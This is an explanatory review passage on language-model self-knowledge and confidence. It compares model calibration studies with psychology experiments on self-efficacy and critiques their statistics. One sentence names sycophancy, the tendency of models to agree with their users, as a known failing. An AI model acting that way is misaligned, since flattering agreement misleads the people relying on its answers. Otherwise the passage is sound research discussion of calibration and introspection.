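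Moran and Whiting also calculated what tau would be if none of the signal were shared. They kept each model's confidence attached to its own results but shuffled the questions separately for each model, which removes the cross terms. Except on MATH, the real values were significantly lower than the shuffled ones. So most of what a model's confidence indicated about its own success also applied to other models.

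Some of the small remaining signal may reflect overall ability. If a weak model reports that it can't answer moderately hard questions and a strong one reports that it can, the confident model will usually do better, even though each report reflects only a rough estimate of the model's overall ability. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, tau fell to around zero on every benchmark except MATH. This supports their interpretation, but the restriction left fewer pairs, and a nonsignificant result from a few pairs is weak evidence that the true value is zero.

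### Contested questions and range restriction

Moran and Whiting also compared the shared confidence factor with the shared performance factor. On SQuAD, the two correlated at .591 across all questions but at only .230 on contested questions, where 10% to 90% of models said yes and 10% to 90% succeeded. They conclude that the models' shared sense of difficulty is accurate mainly for questions that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong.

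Part of this drop would occur in any data. Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when the cases differ less from one another. Height matters in basketball, for example, but it predicts success poorly among professionals because nearly all of them are tall. Dropping the easiest and hardest questions has the same effect. For bell-shaped scores, if the selection multiplies the standard deviation of both scores by s, the new correlation r′ follows approximately from the old one:

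r′ ÷ (1 − r′²) = s² × r ÷ (1 − r²)

The last column below shows what would happen if dropping the agreed questions halved both standard deviations and changed nothing else.

| | All questions | Contested questions | Expected from halving the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | .59 | .23 | .22 |
| OmniMath | .43 | .08 | .13 |
| MMLU-Pro | .38 | .19 | .11 |
| SciCode | .28 | .15 | .07 |
| MATH | .21 | .00 | .05 |
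| LegalBench | .04 | −.03 | .01 |

Halving the spread would account for nearly the whole drop in correlation on SQuAD, and the correlations on MMLU-Pro and SciCode held up better than would be expected from halving. The spread would shrink this much only if many questions lay near 0% or 100%. It isn't clear how many questions the filter removed, because Moran and Whiting report 1,015 contested SQuAD questions, more than the 1,000 they sampled. The fall from .591 to .230 is therefore poor evidence that the models' sense of difficulty fails on contested questions. The pairwise results are better evidence against self-knowledge, because they compare each model's confidence with its own results and with another model's results.

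The yes-or-no format restricts the range as well. A model with a 95% chance of success and one with a 60% chance may both say yes, and the comparison then treats them as equally confident. If confidence follows a bell curve, reducing it to yes or no lowers its correlations by about 20% when a model says yes half the time, and by about 40% when it says yes 90% of the time. Moran and Whiting also asked only once per question in this analysis, at temperature zero, which makes the model choose its most likely wording, so a model that is almost undecided gives the same yes as one that is certain.

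Numerical ratings don't necessarily solve this problem. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5.2, which left little variation to correlate with its results. Across the six models in that study, a confidence rating identified which model had given it much better than it showed whether the answer was right.

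### Other models as predictors

If confidence mostly reflects shared difficulty, other models' confidence should predict a model's success about as well as its own does. Moran and Whiting tested this in seven combinations of model and benchmark. In each, they asked the model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yeses as its confidence. They compared this with the average of all the models' single answers. The average predicted success better in six of the seven cases. For GPT-4o on MATH, the AUROC was .74 for the average and .63 for GPT-4o's own confidence.

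Comparing a model's own confidence with the average confidence of many other models is an unfair test of self-knowledge, because averaging partly cancels out the models' individual errors. Suppose a model's success depends on shared difficulty and on its own particular strengths, and difficulty contributes twice as much variance. Its confidence reflects both, plus noise with twice the variance of difficulty. Its confidence then correlates at .65 with the combination of difficulty and strengths that determines its success, while the average confidence of 19 other models correlates at .77. The average predicts better even though every model has some knowledge of its own strengths. Asking the same model 20 times and averaging its confidence removes some of the noise, but not errors it makes every time, such as misreading a question. A fairer test would be whether adding a model's own confidence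 improves a prediction that already uses the other models' confidence.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared single models, which avoids this advantage. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether a model would answer MMLU questions correctly, without showing them the answer. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate. These figures can't show that Llama lacks self-knowledge, because they don't show that either model could tell which questions Llama would get right.

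Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to judge Llama3.1-8B's answers and got an AUROC of .857. When they trained it on the records of eight models instead, the AUROC rose to .890. Other models' successes and failures evidently helped Qwen predict Llama's.

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, looked for the shared signal in mathematics problems that a model had solved correctly. They measured a problem's difficulty by how many other models failed it. On problems that more of the others failed, the model's solutions were longer (an average correlation of .54), and its answers changed more often when the researchers reworded the problem (.49). The model's own result can't explain these correlations, since it was right every time, but its reliability might, because a model can solve a problem once and fail it on the next attempt. Solution length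 and changes in answers are also measures of behaviour, not self-reports.

### Solving the problem in order to judge it

On MATH, the more confident model did tend to do better, even when the two models were about equally accurate, and tau was above .3 in several pairs. The signal came mainly from pairs with only one reasoning model, meaning a model trained to work through a problem before answering. The median tau in these mixed pairs was .129, while pairs of two models of the same type showed no significant signal.

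Moran and Whiting found that the reasoning models were often solving the problem while explaining whether they could solve it. They counted an explanation as an attempt at the problem if it had at least three of five signs, which included numbered steps, mathematical notation and phrases such as "which gives". They regard the reasoning models' exception as a confound, because they define self-knowledge as assessing an ability without exercising it.

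This probably explains why the mixed pairs stood out, but it doesn't fully explain the pairs of reasoning models. Moran and Whiting say they would expect no signal in those pairs if both models were calculating. But if A gets stuck and B finds the answer, A should say no, B should say yes, and B should do better, which would give a positive tau. Perhaps two reasoning models seldom differ on these problems, or a short attempt poorly predicts the result of the full one.

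A model may judge whether it can solve a problem by solving it. Whether this should count as self-knowledge depends on what the judgement is for. A system that uses confidence to choose which model gets a question saves no computation if each model has to solve it first. A user who wants to know whether to trust an answer may not care how the model formed its confidence. A student asked whether she can solve an equation may also try the first step before replying. Her reply is still about her own ability, but it is closer to confidence in finished work than to self-efficacy in Bandura's sense.

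### Models that predict their own behaviour

The best-known evidence that models have information about themselves that others lack comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict features of their own replies to prompts, such as the second character or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave each model the actual prompt and compared its reply with its prediction.

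Without extra training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common reply. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Greater general ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. A shortage of examples doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower score on Llama either, because its predictions hardly improved after the first 10,000.

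In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour, but it was told nothing about the change. Its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

The advantage had limits. Models could not predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

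Later studies found smaller advantages without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, used tasks such as predicting a particular word in an upcoming reply. They found that models predicted their own responses better than other models did on average (p = .021), which is a lower standard than beating the best of the other models.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps a reader predict its decision in a similar case, such as a patient who differs in one or two details. For the GPT-5 models, their own explanations provided 35.9% of the possible improvement in prediction. Explanations from other model families that had made the same decision provided 31.7%, roughly nine-tenths as much. Across five families, self-explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage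 points. These results suggest that most of what makes the explanations useful is shared between models, and a small part is private to each.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself well only because no other model resembles it as closely. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities each model gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point.

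This control may be too strict. Suppose a model reports its own probabilities accurately except for random error, and k is the correlation between its reports and those probabilities. Its reports will then correlate with another model's probabilities in proportion to the similarity of the two models:

correlation(A's reports, B's probabilities) = k × similarity(A, B)

When A and B are the same model, the similarity is 1 and the correlation is k, which is the end of the same line. An analysis that controls for similarity would therefore find no additional advantage, however accurate the reports were. The more damaging result is the weak agreement between the reports and the probabilities, with a Cohen's kappa of about .25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

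Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict their own behavior by self-simulation, where a model internally works out its reply and then the property it was asked to predict. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would use information other models lack, but deny that it shows introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own internal states. Moran and Whiting's definition seems to exclude self-simulation too, since a model that silently produces its answer is exercising the ability it is supposed to assess.

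### Why both results can hold

Predicting a reply and predicting whether it will be right are different tasks. A model that believes the capital of Australia is Sydney can simulate itself and correctly predict that its reply will begin with "S", but the simulation doesn't show that the reply is wrong. To predict success, the model also needs some sign of whether its knowledge is reliable, such as several competing answers.

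Private information could also help more in predicting behaviour than in predicting success. Binder and colleagues chose models and prompts that produced different behaviour, so knowing what models usually do was of limited help. Models differ much less in which questions they get right. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. On most questions, therefore, a prediction that is correct for one model is also correct for the other.

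Ashuach and colleagues tested whether models have private information about their own success despite this agreement. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's success from its internal activity as it read a question, before it answered. They trained other probes to predict the same model's success from another model's activity. Across all questions, a model's own activity gave no consistent advantage, but it did help on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On trivia, for example, it raised the AUROC by .015 to .034 for the three main models. On mathematics, it gave no advantage even when the models disagreed.

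The selection of questions may exaggerate the factual result. On these questions, the first model fails whenever the other succeeds. If the other model's activity indicates that it knows the answer, the probe will tend to predict that the first model succeeds, so the other model's private information makes the prediction worse. This can only happen if models have private information about their own knowledge, so the result still supports the claim that they do.

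The contrast between facts and mathematics also fits Moran and Whiting's exception. Models differ in which facts they have retained, and some trace of this may be available before a model answers. There may be no sign of whether a long calculation will succeed until the model tries it, and on MATH a model-specific signal appeared mainly when reasoning models attempted the problems.

A model's self-report doesn't always reflect its private information. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the model's explanation, such as length and words like "maybe". The classifier predicted success better than the model's own yes or no on three of the six benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was .71 for the classifier and .63 for GPT-4o's repeated answers. The classifier had learned from graded examples and GPT-4o had not, but the comparison shows that a model's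 yes or no can leave out information that its explanation contains.

Some self-reports do weakly track what the individual model knows. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models rated their confidence in facts about famous and obscure subjects. Confidence correlated with fame overall (.305), but only because models gave higher ratings for the famous group. Among obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to fame (−.005) and weakly related to whether the model had known the particular fact (.134). This pattern fits self-knowledge better than a sense of fame, although an obscure fact that one model knows may also be easier for others.

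How much a model's self-knowledge matters, beyond a sense of which questions are hard, depends on how often models fail on different questions. *Confidence Comes from Experience* describes a method that adjusts a model's confidence after it has answered, using its record on similar tasks. Using another model's record instead usually made the adjusted confidence only slightly less accurate, but it failed where the two models made different mistakes. Those are also the cases where someone choosing between two models most needs to know which to trust.

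## Experiments that change confidence, in people and in models

A model's confidence may contain some information about its ability, but that doesn't show whether confidence affects what the model does. To find out, researchers have to change confidence without changing ability. With people, psychologists often do this by giving them false feedback on their performance. But whatever changes confidence tends to change something else too. A student who is told she did brilliantly on a practice test becomes more confident, and she may also conclude that the test is easy.

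### False wins in Mastermind

In 2002, Vancouver and colleagues raised the self-efficacy of 43 of 87 undergraduates playing Mastermind. These players were falsely told during the game that they had found the hidden pattern after only three guesses, whereas players in the earlier study had needed 6.4 on average. The 43 did worse on the next game than the other students. Because the researchers decided who got the false wins, differences in ability are unlikely to explain the result.

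In a second study meant to find the reason, another 104 undergraduates rated their self-efficacy between games, along with their confidence that they had taken the earlier feedback into account. Players with higher self-efficacy were overconfident about their use of the feedback and made more logic errors, such as guessing a pattern that the clues had already ruled out. This fits the idea that confident people think less carefully. But self-efficacy was measured this time, not manipulated, so the study suggests a mechanism without demonstrating it.

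Another possible explanation is that the false wins made the game seem easy. A player who wins in three guesses learns that quick guesses can succeed, and may then think less, whatever she believes about her own skill.

Bandura called Mastermind a guessing game and also objected that the 2002 studies could not test control theory because they had removed the players' goals. Vancouver answers that the players still had goals, and that he and his colleagues had merely stopped asking about them, because the self-reports had been misleading. This defends the result well but the explanation less well, because confident people should also accept harder goals. The experiment therefore measured the net result of at least two effects and could not separate them.

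Bandura made a similar complaint about a 2008 experiment by Vancouver, More and Yoder, which Beck and Schmidt describe. Participants had to click on moving squares on a screen. Before each one, they learned its size and chose how much time to give it, from zero to ten seconds. They skipped small squares more often, but when they attempted one, they gave it more time than a large square. Confidence thus seemed to make people more willing to try but less willing to spend time. Bandura objected that the instruction to "do your best" gave participants no definite standard. Vancouver replies that hitting each square was a clear goal. A more serious problem is that small squares are harder to hit, so participants may have allowed more time because the task required it, regardless of their confidence.

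### A negative effect between people

Most of the negative findings came from following the same people over time. In *Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance*, Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues (2014) tested whether the effect could also be negative between people, by giving different people different levels of self-efficacy for solving anagrams. Higher self-efficacy reduced motivation and the quality of the work. It also led people to take on more tasks, apparently because they put less effort into each one.

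Within each experimental group, however, self-efficacy correlated positively with quality, at an average of .35. Someone who surveyed either group alone would have found that confident people did better and might have recommended boosting confidence, even though the boost in the experiment made the work worse. The confidence people brought to the anagrams partly reflected their ability, unlike the confidence the experimenter assigned.

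### What changes the sign

How confidence relates to the time people spend on a problem depends partly on whether time is limited. In a mathematics test by Beck and Schmidt, 70 students answered six blocks of seven problems. The researchers randomly gave some students seven minutes per block and the others as long as they liked. In the timed group, where students had a reason to save time for later problems, each ten-point rise in a student's own confidence went with 5.3 seconds less per problem. In the untimed group, which had no such reason, it went with 12.5 seconds more.

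A time trend could produce the same reversal. Students spent about 44 seconds more per problem in the first block than in the last, and their confidence fell as the test went on. The timed group had at most 60 seconds per problem, so its times almost certainly fell less steeply than the untimed group's. The analysis removed a single trend shared by both groups, which leaves a downward trend in the untimed group's times and an upward one in the timed group's, while confidence fell. The slopes relating time to confidence would then differ in sign even if confidence had no effect on time.

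Beck and Schmidt's second experiment avoids this problem. They gave 74 working adults 25 minutes to divide between two tasks, choosing stocks and solving mathematics problems, with each task worth up to 50 points. After a practice round with the stocks, they told a random half that they had scored 46 and the rest that they had scored 22, regardless of their actual scores.

| | Told they scored 46 | Told they scored 22 |
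|---|---|---|
| Confidence with stocks (0 to 10) | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| Confidence with mathematics (0 to 10) | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Goal for stocks (points) | 44.1 | 41.5 |
| Time planned for stocks (minutes) | 10.2 | 11.6 |

The confident group aimed higher but set aside less time, which is good evidence that confidence affects how people allocate effort. The evidence about performance is weaker. The two groups' total scores did not differ significantly. Beck and Schmidt infer a benefit for people who had planned too much time for the stocks, but they rely on a correlation between time and scores. Participants chose their own times, so those who struggled with stocks may have asked for more.

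The effect of self-efficacy also depends on the reward. In three experiments with 76, 99 and 111 participants, researchers varied both self-efficacy and the size of the reward. Higher self-efficacy improved performance when the reward was high and reduced it when the reward was low. People seem to hold back effort mainly when little is at stake. The effect may also depend on earlier results. In a task with many trials, higher self-efficacy was followed by better performance after poor results and worse performance after good ones. Confidence may help people keep trying after a failure but let them relax after a success. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would give, because the successes and failures were people's own rather than assigned by the researchers.

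Other experiments found no effect, or a positive one. Cinks and Austers (2021), in *Success and Failure Effect on Self-Efficacy and Performance*, had 80 people shoot a wooden puck at a target area with a rubber band. After 20 shots, a randomly chosen half were told that they had beaten 50% of earlier participants, and the rest were told that they had done worse than 50%. The first group then expected to hit the target with 44 of 100 shots, and the second group expected 36. On the next 20 shots, the first group hit it 41% of the time and the second group 45%, but the difference was not significant. Yet confidence and performance were positively correlated across people, probably because both reflected skill.

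Cinks and Austers think this is somewhat more favourable to control theory, but control theory predicts that the less confident group will do better, and the experiment was too small to show whether it did. The figures give a 95% confidence interval of about −11 to +3 percentage points for the effect of positive feedback. This excludes an improvement as large as the nine-point difference in expectations, but not a modest effect in either direction.

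In *When the chips are down*, Coffee and Rees had 80 people throw darts blindfolded and told them they had failed. Those led to believe that the cause was beyond their control and unlikely to change had lower self-efficacy and threw worse, as Bandura would expect. But someone who hears that the cause is beyond her control also learns that effort is pointless, and might stop trying for that reason alone.

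### Models deciding whether to accept work

Barkan and colleagues gave models true results, rather than the false ones used to change people's confidence in these experiments, and measured how the models' confidence and decisions changed. They first measured confidence without giving the models any results. Each model estimated its percentage chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers switched off reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before judging it. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and generally better at telling which tasks they would solve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, though several were better than most of the Claude models at telling which tasks they would solve.

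The researchers then offered each model nine work contracts in a row. The model earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. Before each decision, it stated its chance of success, and after each accepted contract it learned the result, which stayed in its context. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and earned about nothing throughout. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures.

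The profits came mostly from accepting fewer contracts, with only slight improvements in discrimination. An invented set of 100 contracts shows how this can happen:

| Stated chance of success | Tasks the model can solve | Tasks it can't solve |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 15 |
| 80% | 20 | 35 |

If the model accepts every contract, it wins $50 and loses $50. If it accepts only the contracts it rates at 90%, it wins $30 and loses $15, for a profit of $15. Its stated confidence and its AUROC of 0.65 are the same in both cases. An overconfident model can therefore make good decisions if it acts only when its stated confidence is high enough.

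Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their inflated estimates. They tested whether each model accepted contracts above some threshold of confidence and declined those below it, allowing the threshold to depend on how much money the model had. The decisions fitted such thresholds closely. The researchers then calculated how much each model valued money. At the threshold p, a model with wealth w is indifferent between accepting and declining:

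p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here u is the utility of a given amount of money. Rearranged, this gives:

(u(w + 1) − u(w)) ÷ (u(w) − u(w − 1)) = (1 − p) ÷ p

For any threshold between 0% and 100%, the right-hand side is positive, so utility must rise with wealth under this calculation. Barkan and colleagues count that rise as a sign of rationality, but no model with such thresholds could have failed the test.

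The close fit of the thresholds is evidence of consistency, but it is less informative for a model that accepts nearly every contract, because a very low threshold then predicts almost all its decisions. The fit also doesn't show that confidence caused the decisions. The models wrote the percentage and then the decision in the same reply, and a model that has just written "95%" may continue with "YES" because the two go together in ordinary text. Researchers could test for a causal effect by inserting a different percentage and seeing whether the decision changes.

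The researchers also interpret thresholds above 50% as risk aversion, meaning that the models gave more weight to losing a dollar than to winning one. But a high threshold may instead correct for overconfidence. If a model succeeds on only half the tasks it rates at 80%, then 80% is the right threshold even if the model is risk-neutral.

### What else changes in a context window

Usually, only the text in a deployed model's context changes while it works. By the ninth contract in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the context included the results of earlier attempts, but it was also much longer and contained repeated reminders to reflect on past successes and failures. The opening instructions said that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence and that the model should be "more judicious in the future". A model could therefore become more cautious by following instructions, without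 learning anything about its ability. Running the same conversations without results, or with false ones, would help separate these explanations.

The design does solve some problems in the human studies. The 512 sequences of contracts covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so a solvable task was equally likely to follow either kind. Researchers could hold the length of the conversation constant by comparing the ninth decision after mostly solvable tasks with the ninth decision after mostly unsolvable ones. They should not compare each result with the average for its own sequence, because with nine contracts the centring artifact would create a correlation of −0.125 between one result and the next.

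The choice of tasks limits what the experiment shows about self-knowledge. For most of the models, it used only the 271 tasks that every model had solved and the 193 that every model had failed. A model could therefore make perfect decisions just by recognizing which tasks are hard for models in general.

In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new estimate after every step of a longer task. Ten models worked on 499 real software problems and could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, on each problem. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

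An upward drift in average confidence is a mistake even if we never learn how the tasks turned out. A good forecaster raises some estimates and lowers others as evidence comes in, but her average over many tasks should stay about the same. If she could expect it to rise by ten points, she should have started ten points higher. A forecaster who starts out overconfident should lower her estimates as she discovers problems, but the Sonnet models' estimates rose.

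The models quickly became more confident on tasks they would complete, so their discrimination improved at first. But then their confidence gradually rose on tasks they would fail too, and discrimination fell below its starting level. Several models recovered much of the lost discrimination when asked to reflect on the finished work. Perhaps models treat the amount of work they have done as a sign of success. Having to estimate their confidence after every step may also contribute to the drift, since the earlier estimates remain in view. Asking for an estimate only once in some runs, at a randomly chosen step, would show whether the repeated questions have this effect.

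### Encouragement as a prompt

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, tried to change models' self-efficacy directly. They wrote 18 short additions to a prompt, six in each of three tones. An encouraging one was "Your correct answer is much appreciated!", a provocative one "Show me the right answer." and a critical one "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes." Three early chatbots attempted 23 kinds of task with and without them. On the nine harder kinds, the average accuracies were:

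| | No addition | Encouraging | Provocative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 26.3% | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| Vicuna | 22.7% | 24.9% | 24.2% | 24.6% |
| GPT-3.5, without the shuffled-objects task | 61.1% | 63.3% | 60.6% | 61.3% |

All three tones seemed to help, but the last row shows that GPT-3.5's gains from provocation and criticism came entirely or almost entirely from one task, tracking seven objects as people swap them. Without an addition, Llama 2 scored only 2.4% on that task, while guessing among seven options would give about 14%. It probably didn't give its answers in a form the scoring recognised. With the additions it scored between 12% and 15%, about the same as guessing, so the extra sentences may have changed the format of its answers rather than its skill.

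The results are also hard to explain by self-efficacy. Chen and colleagues report that encouragement raised ChatGPT's self-efficacy scores and criticism lowered them, yet average accuracy rose in both cases. If higher self-efficacy improves performance, the critical prompts should have lowered accuracy. Two individual prompts give some support for a link. One critical prompt produced both very low self-efficacy and poor accuracy, and one encouraging prompt did well on both. But a prompt can affect a model's self-rating and its answers separately. A model that has just read praise may repeat it when asked about itself, so its rating would mostly reflect the prompt.

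Chen and colleagues also say that the models improved most on tasks of medium difficulty, as psychologists would expect of people. Llama 2 and Vicuna did, but GPT-3.5 improved most on the hardest tasks. Chen and colleagues sorted the tasks by each model's original accuracy, so regression to the mean would produce some improvement on the "hardest" ones even if the prompts had no effect.

"Show me the right answer" is an instruction and contains no claim about the model's ability. Any added sentence can change what a model writes next, so the results need a comparison that is still missing, with a neutral sentence of similar length, such as a remark about the weather. Researchers could then keep the instruction the same and vary only the claim about ability, as in "you usually solve these" and "you usually fail these". Until someone makes these comparisons with these prompts, the results show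 that wording can affect accuracy, but not that self-efficacy does.

### The same answer under another name

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* isolates confidence better, because the same answer stood either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. The model then rated how likely it was to be right. The table shows how many percentage points higher its confidence was, on average, when the answer appeared to be its own:

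| | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, academic questions (MMLU) | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open models, school mathematics | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six open models, common misconceptions | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, academic questions (MMLU) | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The effect varied greatly between models. On stated percentages for MMLU, it was 35 points for Qwen3-30B and less than two for Llama 3.1 70B. But its direction was consistent, and opposite to what sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would produce.

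The wording changed along with the position, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of either. For percentages, the models rated "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Testing each wording in each position would show how much wording and position each contribute.

The multiple-choice test also gave the models false information. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so in the "own" version a model appeared to have given answers that it would never have chosen. Suppose a model gets 70% of such questions right and its confidence reflects this. Being told that it chose an answer is then good evidence for that answer, which would otherwise have only a 25% chance of being right. If the model fully accepted this evidence each time, it would give each option 70%, for a total of 280%. The actual totals ranged from about 198% to 315% for "own"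 answers and from 135% to 243% for the user's. Part of what the researchers call ownership bias could therefore be a reasonable inference from false information, much like the confidence of someone who believes a false test score.

The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer, because this improved calibration. But anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will tend to improve calibration, and they did not report whether the model's confidence also became better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

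### Effort in people and in models

Confidence can lower people's performance because people control how much effort they make, and effort takes time and energy. The confident Mastermind players reasoned less carefully, and the confident stock pickers set aside less time. A model does not get tired, and its closest equivalent to effort is how much text it produces before answering, or how often it runs tests or checks its work. A reasoning model that is confident in an answer might stop early. As with people, stopping early could leave more resources for other tasks or let a mistake through.

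None of the three model studies tested this. Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning in the first two experiments, so confidence could affect only whether a model accepted a task. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, and the ownership experiment ended with the confidence rating. Bhattacharyya and colleagues came closer by letting models decline questions, but their prompts asked models to consider their confidence and ability, and were not designed to make them more or less confident.

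The software tasks could provide some evidence, because the researchers recorded both the model's confidence after each action and when it submitted its work. But a correlation between high confidence and early submission would not show that one causes the other, since easy tasks produce both. Researchers would have to raise or lower confidence on the same task. They could start with the ownership experiment, which presents the same answer as either the model's own or the user's, and then let the model decide whether to check the answer before submitting it. If it checked its "own" answers less often and so missed more mistakes, it would resemble the overconfident Mastermind players. Researchers would also need to confirm that the change in confidence caused the difference in checking, because a model might check a user's answer more carefully if its training rewarded it for helping users.
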